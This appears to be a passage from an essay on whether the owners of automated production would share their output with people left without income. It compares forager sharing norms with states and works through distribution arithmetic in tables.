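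| Response to need | More people are in need, and helping each one costs less | Depends on whether people who respond to need have the means |

The cost could fall a great deal. If providing everyone with today's standard of living takes 60 per cent of a country's output, it would take only 6 per cent of an economy ten times as large. By the earlier arithmetic, a generous country would then have a smaller disadvantage against a ruthless one.

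Someone who helps only in the hope of a return won't spend even a penny if they expect nothing back. But suppose an owner cares about a stranger's welfare one-thousandth as much as their own. The owner would then help whenever the stranger gained over a thousand times as much welfare as the owner lost. Help from a family on a modest income would rarely meet that condition, but help from someone so rich that another million makes no noticeable difference often would. Whether owners have a little goodwill or none therefore matters more as they become richer.

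Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities more expensive even as the economy grew. Owners may also have ambitions with no natural limit, such as colonising Mars, an example Drago and Laine give. Feeding a million people would take only a small share of the economy's output, but these owners would still have to give up something they wanted in order to do it.

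### Who owns the surplus?

Automation could leave most people short at once, as a drought can, so they couldn't protect each other by pooling risk. Unlike a drought, it would increase the total output available to share, but the people most willing to share that output might not have it.

Suppose ten households each earn 10 units. Machines then double total output to 200, all of which goes to the one household that owns the machines. That household would have to give up 90 units, or 45 per cent of the total, to restore the other nine to their old incomes.

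| Who owns the machines, and what people are willing to give | Average willingness to give | What each of the nine others receives |
|---|---|---|
| One household owns them and gives 1%; the others would each give half | 45% | 0.2 |
| One household owns them and gives 20%; the others would give nothing | 2% | 4.4 |
| All ten own equal shares and give nothing | 0% | 20 |

The nine households do best where nobody is generous and worst where average generosity is highest, because nearly all the generous people there have nothing to give. Surveys of how kind people are, and studies of how foragers treated each other, are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a few people owned the machines. If output rose tenfold instead of doubling, the single owner could restore everyone's old income by giving up only 9 per cent of its income, but the others would still depend on that one household's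 decision.

Ownership also has to come with control. Equatorial Guinea's state receives large sums from oil, but the president's circle decides who gets the money. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent political violence, while giving them a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively. Owners might therefore have a reason to share a lot, as long as unrest could still hurt them.

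### From a band to a state

People in a camp of thirty know who is ill, who has eaten and who is keeping meat back. In a country of millions, voters and owners learn about most people in need from news reports, statistics and politicians. A sentence or two about a welfare claimant's effort can change what people think he deserves, so whoever supplies that information has a lot of influence. Owners could also live far from anyone in need and seldom see the distress that prompts many people to help.

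Kinship matters little at the scale of a state. Most people in a forager camp have relatives nearby and are connected to others through them, but two strangers in a large country share almost no recent ancestry. An appeal to national identity may make them feel like family, but it can also firmly exclude people who live and work alongside citizens, as it does in the Gulf monarchies.

Members of a band can also punish a man who hoards by mocking him, refusing him a share of their own meat or moving to another camp. His hoard is usually worth little anyway, because meat rots. An owner of machines, by contrast, can store wealth for generations and pay for protection. Moving to another country requires a government's permission, and it puts pressure on the owner only if he needs the people who leave. Foragers can punish a hoarder by leaving partly because he will want their help or meat later,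 so this check on hoarding does depend on their being useful to him.

States have some advantages over bands, however. They can tax people who feel no sympathy for the recipients, and can support people who have no family or friends. The Ache killed some children who had lost their parents, whereas an orphan in Norway has a legal right to care. But courts and officials have to enforce that right, and an owner rich enough to influence them is much harder to restrain than a hunter who will not share his catch.
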